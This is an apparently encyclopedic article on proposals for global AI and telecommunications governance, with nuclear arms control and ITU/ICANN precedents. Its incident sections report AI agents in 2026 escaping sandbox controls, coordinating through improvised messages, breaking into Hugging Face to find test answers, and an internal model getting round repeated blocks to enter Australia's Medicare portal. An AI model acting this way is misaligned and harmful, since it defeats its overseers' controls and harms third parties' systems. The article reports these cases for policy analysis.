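# Global Governance Organisations for AI and Digital Communications

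## Why some argue that AI and digital communications need global institutions

Global governance of AI and digital communications covers the rules, agreements and bodies through which countries jointly manage artificial intelligence and the networks and services that carry messages, calls and data. Little of it exists yet for AI, where most binding rules come from national law and, in Europe, European Union law. Some researchers and politicians want states to create an intergovernmental organisation by treaty, with its own staff, budget and mandate. More than 20 leaders have joined a call for an international institution on AI. Others prefer multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society share decisions, as they do in managing internet names. Still others oppose any global authority over AI.

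According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations raised it.

### Two kinds of harm

Catastrophic harm is damage on the scale of mass death, the collapse of critical systems or the permanent loss of human control over AI. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) use a threshold from a UN disaster assessment of more than 10 million deaths or more than 10 trillion dollars of damage. Their list of possible misuses includes an artificial pandemic, in which someone uses an AI model to help create a pathogen. No AI system has yet caused such harm, so this half of the argument rests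 on forecasts about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all fields.

Liberty-related harm is the loss of freedom through mass surveillance, censorship, spyware or the concentration of power in a few states or firms. Many cases have already occurred. Indian state authorities, for example, frequently shut down internet access to head off social or political unrest, according to *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a collection of essays from the London institute Chatham House (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). A shutdown cuts off everyone in the area, whatever they were doing online. Governments impose these shutdowns, and governments would also be the members of any intergovernmental organisation that tried to stop them.

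The argument for a global body has four premises: harm crosses borders, a country that restrains itself alone loses ground to its competitors, firms can move to jurisdictions with lax rules, and a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI and communications. Each premise is plausible, but each also faces a serious counterargument.

### Harm crosses borders

Two incidents in 2026 are relevant to this premise. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out a task on their own using software and the internet.

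In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, left each other messages on an improvised board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to their test. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's premises and took no payment. It also described a hack that the agents had coordinated over several days.

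Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI said publicly five days later that the agents were its own, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, though, so one firm's agents harmed another firm, but the harm did not clearly cross a national border.

The Australian case crossed a border. At his New York *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that on 18 June an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicine was repeatedly blocked, then got around the blocks and into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators had found no sign that it had reached personal information.

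Much of Albanese's anger concerned the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days went by before the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

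The breach of the statistics portal did little damage and was far less serious than mass death. It supports the narrower claim that a test in one country can reach a government's computers in another, and that the government may depend on the company to find out. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" and expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

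National law can do much about this without a treaty. Mondaq notes that British and EU duties to report a data breach still apply to the victim when the attacker is an AI agent. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes Australia's plans for a regulator, legislated standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, financial penalties, and a duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents. It is not clear that the June breach broke any Australian law, and according to Mondaq it is similarly unclear who is responsible for an agent's acts. But a parliament can fill such gaps, and the Australian government itself caused some of the delay in September, which a global body would not have prevented.

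Enforcing national rules abroad is the harder problem. An Australian penalty works on a company with customers or assets in Australia, but it does little against a laboratory that has neither, or against someone running a copied model from a third country.

### Competition punishes restraint

A company or country that slows down for safety may lose the lead to one that does not. Hausenloy and Dennis warn of a "tragedy of the commons", in which each party gains by overusing a resource that all of them depend on. In their version, that resource is humanity's capacity to adapt to rapid technological change.

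Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack is a small example of how a developer can lose business by restricting its model. The company first tried a leading commercial model, but the safety guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the queries. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports the episode and a complaint from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, that safety restrictions put American models at a competitive disadvantage against Chinese models that did not face them.

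In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their frontier AI programmes or to race. Each pair of numbers shows how well the two states do, with A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by racing: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

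If the game also includes a body that detects racing with probability p and imposes a penalty c on any racer it catches, the expected penalty for racing is p × c. Racing gains a player exactly one point whatever the other side does, so restraint is the better choice when p × c > 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten.

Verification, the gathering of evidence that a party is keeping its commitments, raises p. Enforcement, the response to a detected breach, supplies c. A body that is weak at one can compensate with the other up to a point, but if either p or c is zero, it deters nobody. False alarms weaken deterrence. If the body also punishes a restrained state by mistake with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × c > 1.

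Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but that racing is disastrous for the racer too, so that if either state or both race, each suffers an expected loss of D. If B restrains, A now does better to restrain as well whenever D exceeds 1, because 4 − D is less than 3. If B races, A suffers the loss whatever it does and still gains one point by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one results depends on how far each state trusts the other to restrain. If q is the probability A assigns to B restraining, A does better to restrain when q × D > 1. With D at 5, A needs to be only slightly more than 20 per cent confident that B will restrain.

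A global body could help in that situation without punishing anyone. It could convince both governments that the danger is real, which would raise their estimates of D, and reassure each about the other, which would raise q.

It is hard to say whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust, because nobody can observe the payoffs and the governments disagree about D. Restraint is sometimes in a party's own interest. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after the Hugging Face incident, though no treaty required it to. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own technical account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings beforehand, so self-interest produced restraint only after the damage. A national law can slow every company in one country at once, which ends the domestic part of the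 race, but a law that binds every American company would not resolve Sacks's complaint about China.

### Firms can move to lax jurisdictions

A company that dislikes one country's rules can threaten to build elsewhere, and a government that wants its investment may soften the rules in advance. MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) reports that Albanese told business leaders in August that Australia hoped to attract frontier AI and large training data centres. He promised a national framework in the same speech. This is evidence that states court AI firms, but not that they lower their standards to win them.

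Training frontier models takes an enormous amount of compute (processing power, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP), so it requires many data centres, which are hard to move. But Hausenloy and Dennis point out that once a developer has trained and released a model, others can copy it to any computer and distribute it cheaply across borders.

Market access rules weaken the threat of relocation because they apply to any company that sells into a market, wherever it is based. A company that moves abroad escapes them only if it also stops selling there. The EU's AI Act works this way and covers a market of some 450 million people. According to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the European Commission's AI Office responded to the 2026 incidents by demanding detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, about security incidents in their cybersecurity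 tests.

However, this method has limits. Krasodomski and colleagues observe that the AI Act has no legal force outside the EU's single market. Rules about products on sale may also fit poorly with models that are not on sale. An internal research model drove the Hugging Face break-in, and an internal model entered the Medicare portal.

There is also a case for letting rule-makers compete. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work. When countries try different ones, each can copy what succeeds elsewhere, a bad rule harms only one country, and people and firms can leave a country that governs them badly. A single global standard gives up these advantages, and a treaty that needs many countries' agreement to amend would be slow to correct. I find this argument persuasive for most harms but much less so for catastrophic ones.

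Some argue that AI needs global institutions because one country's loose rules can harm others. If a country gets its rules on chatbot labels wrong, its neighbours can learn from the mistake, but a pandemic that starts in the country with the loosest rules would spread to other countries.

### A few companies and states hold the power

Hausenloy and Dennis found that compute and AI safety expertise were concentrated in a few private companies, mostly in the United States. Krasodomski and colleagues describe the same pattern in communications. Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and it was unclear who controlled the service's use and availability. In peacetime, too, companies' terms of service set norms on privacy and free expression for billions of people, most of whom live in countries with little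 influence over the companies or the US government.

Yet states have more power over these companies than the premise suggests. ETV Bharat reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from public access after the US government imposed export controls, and restored access once the government lifted them. One national government was able to do this alone, though for people outside the United States the episode suggests the opposite, since a foreign government decided what they could use. Governments can also use competition law to break up or restrain a dominant firm, or build alternatives themselves. One essay in the Chatham House collection proposes a publicly owned British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC.

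Opponents who care most about liberty argue that a global body with real authority over AI would be a new concentration of power. They would rather have a dozen rival companies and governments than one institution above them all.

### Joining AI and communications, or keeping them apart

Someone could accept all four premises and still want separate bodies for AI and for communications. Those who want to govern the two together point out that agents act through networks. The OpenAI agents did their damage by gaining internet access and communicating with one another, so controlling an agent partly means controlling its connections.

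Surveillance also links AI to digital communications. A shortage of people to read and listen used to limit interception, and AI removes much of that limit. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. That use was defensive, but a security service could apply the same ability to its citizens' messages.

The people who negotiate and police an agreement would also need devices and channels that the other parties cannot tap, because inspectors would carry company secrets and diplomats would discuss their governments' fallback positions. The July incident gives some idea of the difficulty, since the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. The company used a model on its own servers for its investigation, and The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* mentions as an advantage that this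 kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, on the company's systems.

The argument for separate organisations is that preventing a catastrophe requires closer monitoring of who has compute, what they are training and what their agents are doing, while protecting liberty requires limiting what the powerful can see of everyone else. If one organisation does both, the monitoring built for laboratories may spread to private messages.

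Separating the governance of AI from that of digital communications may also make agreement easier. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO)* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) noted that in 2023 China proposed to ban language models whose content "subverts state power", while the United States was likely to want maximum freedom. Governments that disagree this much about speech might still agree to report escaped agents to each other, provided they don't have to settle censorship first. The need for secure channels does not require a joint organisation, because an AI inspectorate could buy or build good equipment.

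### The powers a global body could hold

Proposals range from a body that publishes reports to one that owns the most advanced AI. From weakest to strongest, the powers are these:

1. Assess evidence. The body reviews the science and tells governments what experts know, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
2. Set standards. It writes technical norms or model laws, which states and companies adopt if they choose.
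3. Receive incident reports. Companies or governments notify it when something goes wrong, and it warns the others. A duty to report on discovery could have alerted Australia in August instead of September.
4. Certify. It tests a model or a company against a standard and issues a certificate, which customers or national regulators can then demand.
5. Inspect. Its staff enter laboratories and data centres to check what is happening there, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites. METR's visit to OpenAI was a voluntary relative of this, and it concentrated on a single week in July and left out OpenAI's own investigation.
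6. License. Nobody may train or release a model above a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which an agreed duty or response begins, without the body's permission.
7. Sanction. It punishes violators itself or obliges its members to do so, through fines, trade limits or the loss of benefits.
8. Own the technology. It builds or holds the most advanced AI itself. The international research facility that Krasodomski and colleagues discuss, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, is a mild version, since private laboratories would carry on beside it.

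Several advocates ask only for what is near the top of this list. Mulgan and colleagues want an observatory that would assess evidence, keep a standard database of incidents and a registry of important AI systems, and draft model laws, while governments kept the right to prescribe. Hausenloy and Dennis think that the UN lacks the technical capacity to regulate frontier models and should build norms and consensus while that capacity grows. In the invented example, such bodies affect D and q. Only inspection and sanctions strongly affect p and c, so if governments really face a prisoner's dilemma, an observatory will not resolve it.

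Three objections apply to all of these bodies, and they grow with the powers.

The sovereignty objection is that governments will not, and perhaps should not, give an outside body authority over a technology they rely on for wealth and military strength. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

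One objection is that global rules would be hard to enforce. A rule without a penalty affects only those who already intended to comply, and the states with the most advanced AI are the hardest to penalise. Software is also easier to hide than a missile, so violations may go undetected.

An institution is captured when a state, a company or its own staff steers it to serve their own interests against its mandate. A body that relies on a few AI companies for its expertise is vulnerable to this. The more power the body holds, the more its captor gains, and with enough power, a captured institution founded to prevent catastrophe could itself become the gravest threat to liberty.

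## Nuclear control: the Baruch Plan and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments have seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology once before. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused. In 1957 states founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which mainly checks what governments declare to it. Today the Harnessing AI Risk proposal invokes the 1946 plan, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a body similar to the IAEA for AI.

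### Two plans in 1946

The American offer began with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They explain that the consultants expected inspection alone to fail, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. States would keep their power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

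Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, toughened the plan and presented it on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he justified international ownership by arguing that if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands would be proof of a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its owner's intentions. The authority would also license and inspect less dangerous activities, and it alone could research atomic explosives, so that it would know what to look for.

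Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations to the consultants' plan, which had relied on openness and cooperation. He reckoned that a state could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, so Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

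Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would then pass national laws to punish violations, and two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, with the veto intact. *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from that July by the N.Z. Press Association, says Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Council could also impose sanctions. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace.

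### Why the talks failed

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan could go no further. The U.S. Department of Energy, in its history of the talks, calls them "a debate in name only", because neither side showed any inclination to change its position.

The order of the steps was one obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, because the United States would have disarmed before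 anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a conflict between transparency and security. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet sites to a surprise attack and might have weakened the regime. In the earlier example, two states get 3 each if both show restraint and 1 each if both race. Suppose that inspection lowers a state's payoff by 5p, where p is the chance that inspectors would catch it racing, because better inspection exposes more secrets. A state inside the treaty then gets 3 − 5p, which is more than the 1 it gets from an open race only if p is below 0.4. Deterrence requires p × c > 1, so the penalty c must exceed 2.5. If the state fears inspection twice as much, p must stay below 0.2 and the penalty must exceed 5. A treaty with light inspection therefore needs heavy punishment, but Stalin would accept neither foreign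 inspectors nor punishment without a veto.

The quarrel over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the remaining members could act as they wished, up to declaring war, whatever the voting rules were. Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise on it.

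The two governments also had little interest in a deal. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb. Many American officials believed that their monopoly would last for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A Soviet history of disarmament in the Marxists Internet Archive gives Moscow's view that the authority would have put Soviet nuclear production under American control and let the United States gather military intelligence. The charge is self-serving, but it had some basis, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN at the time. The same history records later Soviet offers, including one in 1948 to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time. By 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

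Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking or better drafting would have saved the Baruch Plan. Saving it would have taken much larger changes, such as a different Soviet leader or rough military parity between the two sides. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The case does show that a radical plan can become the leading power's official policy within a year of a frightening demonstration, and that officials may support such a plan because they expect the other side to reject it.

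### How the agency works

The IAEA does most of its inspection work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, the agency's term for its checks. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept only the inspections they volunteer for. The agency avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan because it did not try to control the great powers' weapons.

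A state declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its facilities are designed. Under the original rules, it could wait to submit design information for a new plant until about 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. The current rule requires this information as soon as the state decides to build.

**Accounting.** Each facility keeps books much as a bank does. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with a physical count:

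unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg, so if the count finds 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Some may be stuck in pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. This accounting method works poorly at very large plants. One that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

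International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors audit nuclear material records, weigh and sample the material, and check that plants match their declared designs. They leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

The agency decides how often to visit partly by using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out a state making a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. The agency also considers how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium would take only weeks, so it aims to detect a diversion within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which must first be chemically separated, and a year for natural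 and low-enriched uranium, which need far more work. These goals are starting points, and the agency can visit less often where it has more information about the whole country.

Ordinary safeguards work best on what a state has declared. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that the agency's board approved as a model in 1997, requires states to declare more and lets inspectors into more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. If the evidence is good enough, the agency can then draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It has done so for 75 states, according to an EU statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The agency is still evaluating another 63 states that have the protocol in force.

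If a state will not resolve a serious problem, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The board can find the state in non-compliance and must then report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The agency cannot fine anyone, and its inspectors cannot force their way into a site.

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, many of whom work on nuclear power, medicine or safety, and a regular budget of roughly 400 million euros a year. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency drew conclusions for only 175 of those states. The other 15 still had an old form of agreement for countries with very little nuclear material, which gives the agency too little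 access to draw a conclusion.

### What it caught and what it missed

The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited declared Iraqi sites and found the declared material in order, while Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the nuclear complex they were inspecting. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much stronger powers. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this failure.

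The inspectors did better in North Korea. The country gave them its first declaration in 1992, and their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States then froze the plutonium programme for several years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, whose members may withdraw with three months' notice. The agency had detected the false declaration 14 years before North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but nobody with the power to stop the programme did so.

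Iran is the current test of the agency. Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites the government had not declared. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* dates the investigation to 2018. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it.

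The board had still not reported the case to the Security Council. According to a UK government statement (2026), it deferred this duty in June 2025 and again that September to give Iran time to change course. It reported the case on 9 September 2026. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) records 23 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions. Russia and China can veto any sanctions. The agency tries to detect a diversion of bomb-grade material within a month, but this case took about eight years to get from the investigators to the Council.

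By then inspectors could no longer inspect most of the programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists 22 declared facilities and one other location. During the reporting period, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant, which they normally check every quarter. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began in June 2025. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which matches Murphy's figure of ten weapons. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of it survives. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors were in the country's facilities almost every day before the attacks. In November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear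 material.

Iran argues that it does not owe inspectors full access while it is under threat, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The attacks do not excuse Iran's failure to explain the traces, which began years before the bombing. But Iran's complaint repeats a fear Soviet officials had in 1946 that inspection would show an enemy what to bomb. It is also a complaint about capture of the agency. The United States had attacked Iran twice when it co-sponsored the September resolution, and it has since offered 20 million dollars for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has promised to protect confidential information.

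The force used against Iran came from outside the IAEA and destroyed much of the agency's ability to verify Iran's nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate that exposed a violation by a weaker state could lose its ability to verify in the same way.

### Two other ways to inspect

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles and inspected each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the arrangement lasted thirteen years. Each side could check the other directly and had to accept the same intrusion, an arrangement that the first step of the Baruch Plan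 had not offered.

Having states inspect each other becomes unwieldy as more countries join. If 100 states all did so, they would need 4,950 bilateral arrangements. In a dataset of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate.

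The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, is one such institution. It has about 100 inspectors, who enforce a complete ban on chemical weapons and also visit private chemical plants. Its strongest formal power is the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century, even after repeated evidence of chemical attacks in Syria, which members investigated by other means. Accusing a state strains diplomatic relations, especially if that state has a powerful ally, and a failed search would embarrass the accuser.

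Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty that would remove this dependence on an accuser by having unusual patterns in computing trigger inspections automatically. If false alarms sent inspectors into compliant laboratories every month, the treaty would soon lose its members' support.

### Does the nuclear analogy fit AI?

The first objection to the analogy is that trained models are harder to control than nuclear material. Every nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and a state that hands over its plutonium no longer has it. A trained model is a file, so a company that hands one over may have kept a copy. Inspectors can't seal or weigh a file that exists in many places at once.

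Defenders of the analogy reply that training a frontier model still requires a scarce physical input, advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. A country starting from nothing might find it easier to mine and enrich uranium than to reproduce that supply chain. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would accordingly track chips and limit compute.

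However, tracking chips requires a reliable initial count, and companies around the world already own millions of them. Improvements in software also make a fixed compute limit less useful. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement halves every year. After five years it will take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which many more organisations can afford, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be a significant quantity. Controlling chips could slow the training of new frontier models for as long as they need vast numbers of chips, but it does little about models that have already been released.

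The largest AI facilities are at least hard to hide. A data centre that draws as much electricity as a city needs power lines, substations and cooling, all of which satellites can see. In early 2026, the IAEA used commercial satellite images to spot regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. But an image of a data centre does not show what the computers are doing, and a developer could divide some of the work among smaller sites. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, such as the uranium particles inspectors found in Iran years after the activity that Western officials suspect, whereas a finished training run may leave no trace outside the computers that ran it.

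The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on dual use. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but inspectors can measure enrichment. Fuel for most power reactors is below 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, which turned out to be technically impossible. A treaty that relied on an untested method for making AI models safe could repeat this mistake.

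Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to international control than it appears. Zaidi and Dafoe list it among the main differences between AI, which companies lead, and nuclear technology, which governments ran in its first decades. But chemical weapons inspectors have entered private plants since the 1990s, because member states pass laws that require the owners to admit them. AI companies would still have good reason to worry about their secrets. A chemical plant can cover a control panel during a visit, but an AI laboratory would have to give inspectors access to the model they came to test, which may be its most valuable asset.

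Speed is a more serious problem. The agency took six years, from 1991 to 1997, to write a model agreement reflecting the lesson of Iraq, and Iran has still not brought its own version into force. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that a new generation of AI capabilities arrives every 6 to 24 months, so three to twelve generations would appear in six years. They also report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million. An AI inspectorate would struggle to hire people who understood the newest systems, and the companies it inspected could hire away those it found.

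The NPT lets five powers, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons, while the IAEA checks that the other members don't build any. An AI treaty with the same exemption would also leave out the two countries with most of the leading laboratories. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so the leading states have less reason to stop. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are closer precedents, because both brought inspectors into American and Russian sites.

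## Running the internet across borders: the ITU and ICANN

The organisations that manage international communications have an easier job than nuclear inspectors, who look for things that a state may want to hide. A country that ignores communications rules usually harms itself. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, neither gets a clear signal, and a phone company that invents its own numbering can't receive calls from abroad.

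Two bodies do much of the work of running the internet across borders. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva with 194 member states. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private non-profit corporation in California that manages the top level of the internet's system of names and addresses. Governments have argued for more than twenty years over whether the ITU should take over some of ICANN's work.

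### What the ITU does

European states founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines, and it is now a UN agency. Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026) lists the ITU's main tasks as coordinating radio frequencies and satellite orbits, setting technical standards and helping countries develop their networks.

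The ITU's strongest rules concern radio. A treaty called the Radio Regulations divides the spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and mobile phones. A government that wants to launch a satellite network files its plans with the ITU, negotiates with countries whose systems the network might interfere with, and then registers the frequencies. Registration gives the government a recognised claim against later arrivals, but it generally loses that claim if the frequencies are not in use within seven years of the first filing.

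Disputes can go to the Radio Regulations Board, which has 12 members elected by the ITU's member states (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026). Under the ITU's rules, a government decides who may transmit from its territory, even when it uses that right to keep its citizens offline. In 2023 Iran complained to the board that Starlink was serving people in Iran without the government's permission. The board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had registered the satellites, to act. But the board cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter, and Iranians went on using smuggled terminals.

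ITU technical standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. A second treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, covers phone and data services between countries. Its 1988 version was written when most phone companies were state monopolies. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, explain that the caller's country paid the receiving country for each call, often far more than it cost to connect. If callers in a rich country made 10 million minutes of calls a year to a poor one, and callers there made 2 million minutes back, the rich country would pay a net 4 million dollars at 50 cents a minute. The United States opted out of the system in 1997, other countries followed, and internet calls bypassed it. Many developing countries lost foreign currency as a result, which gave them a reason unrelated to censorship to want new rules.

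### The Dubai conference

In December 2012, delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to revise the 1988 treaty. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, insisted that the conference was not about the internet, but member states could propose what they liked. Some proposals would have defined the internet in the treaty and given each government the right to regulate its "national segment". At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates announced a draft that would have given states the right to manage the internet's names, numbers and addresses, which would have covered ICANN's work.

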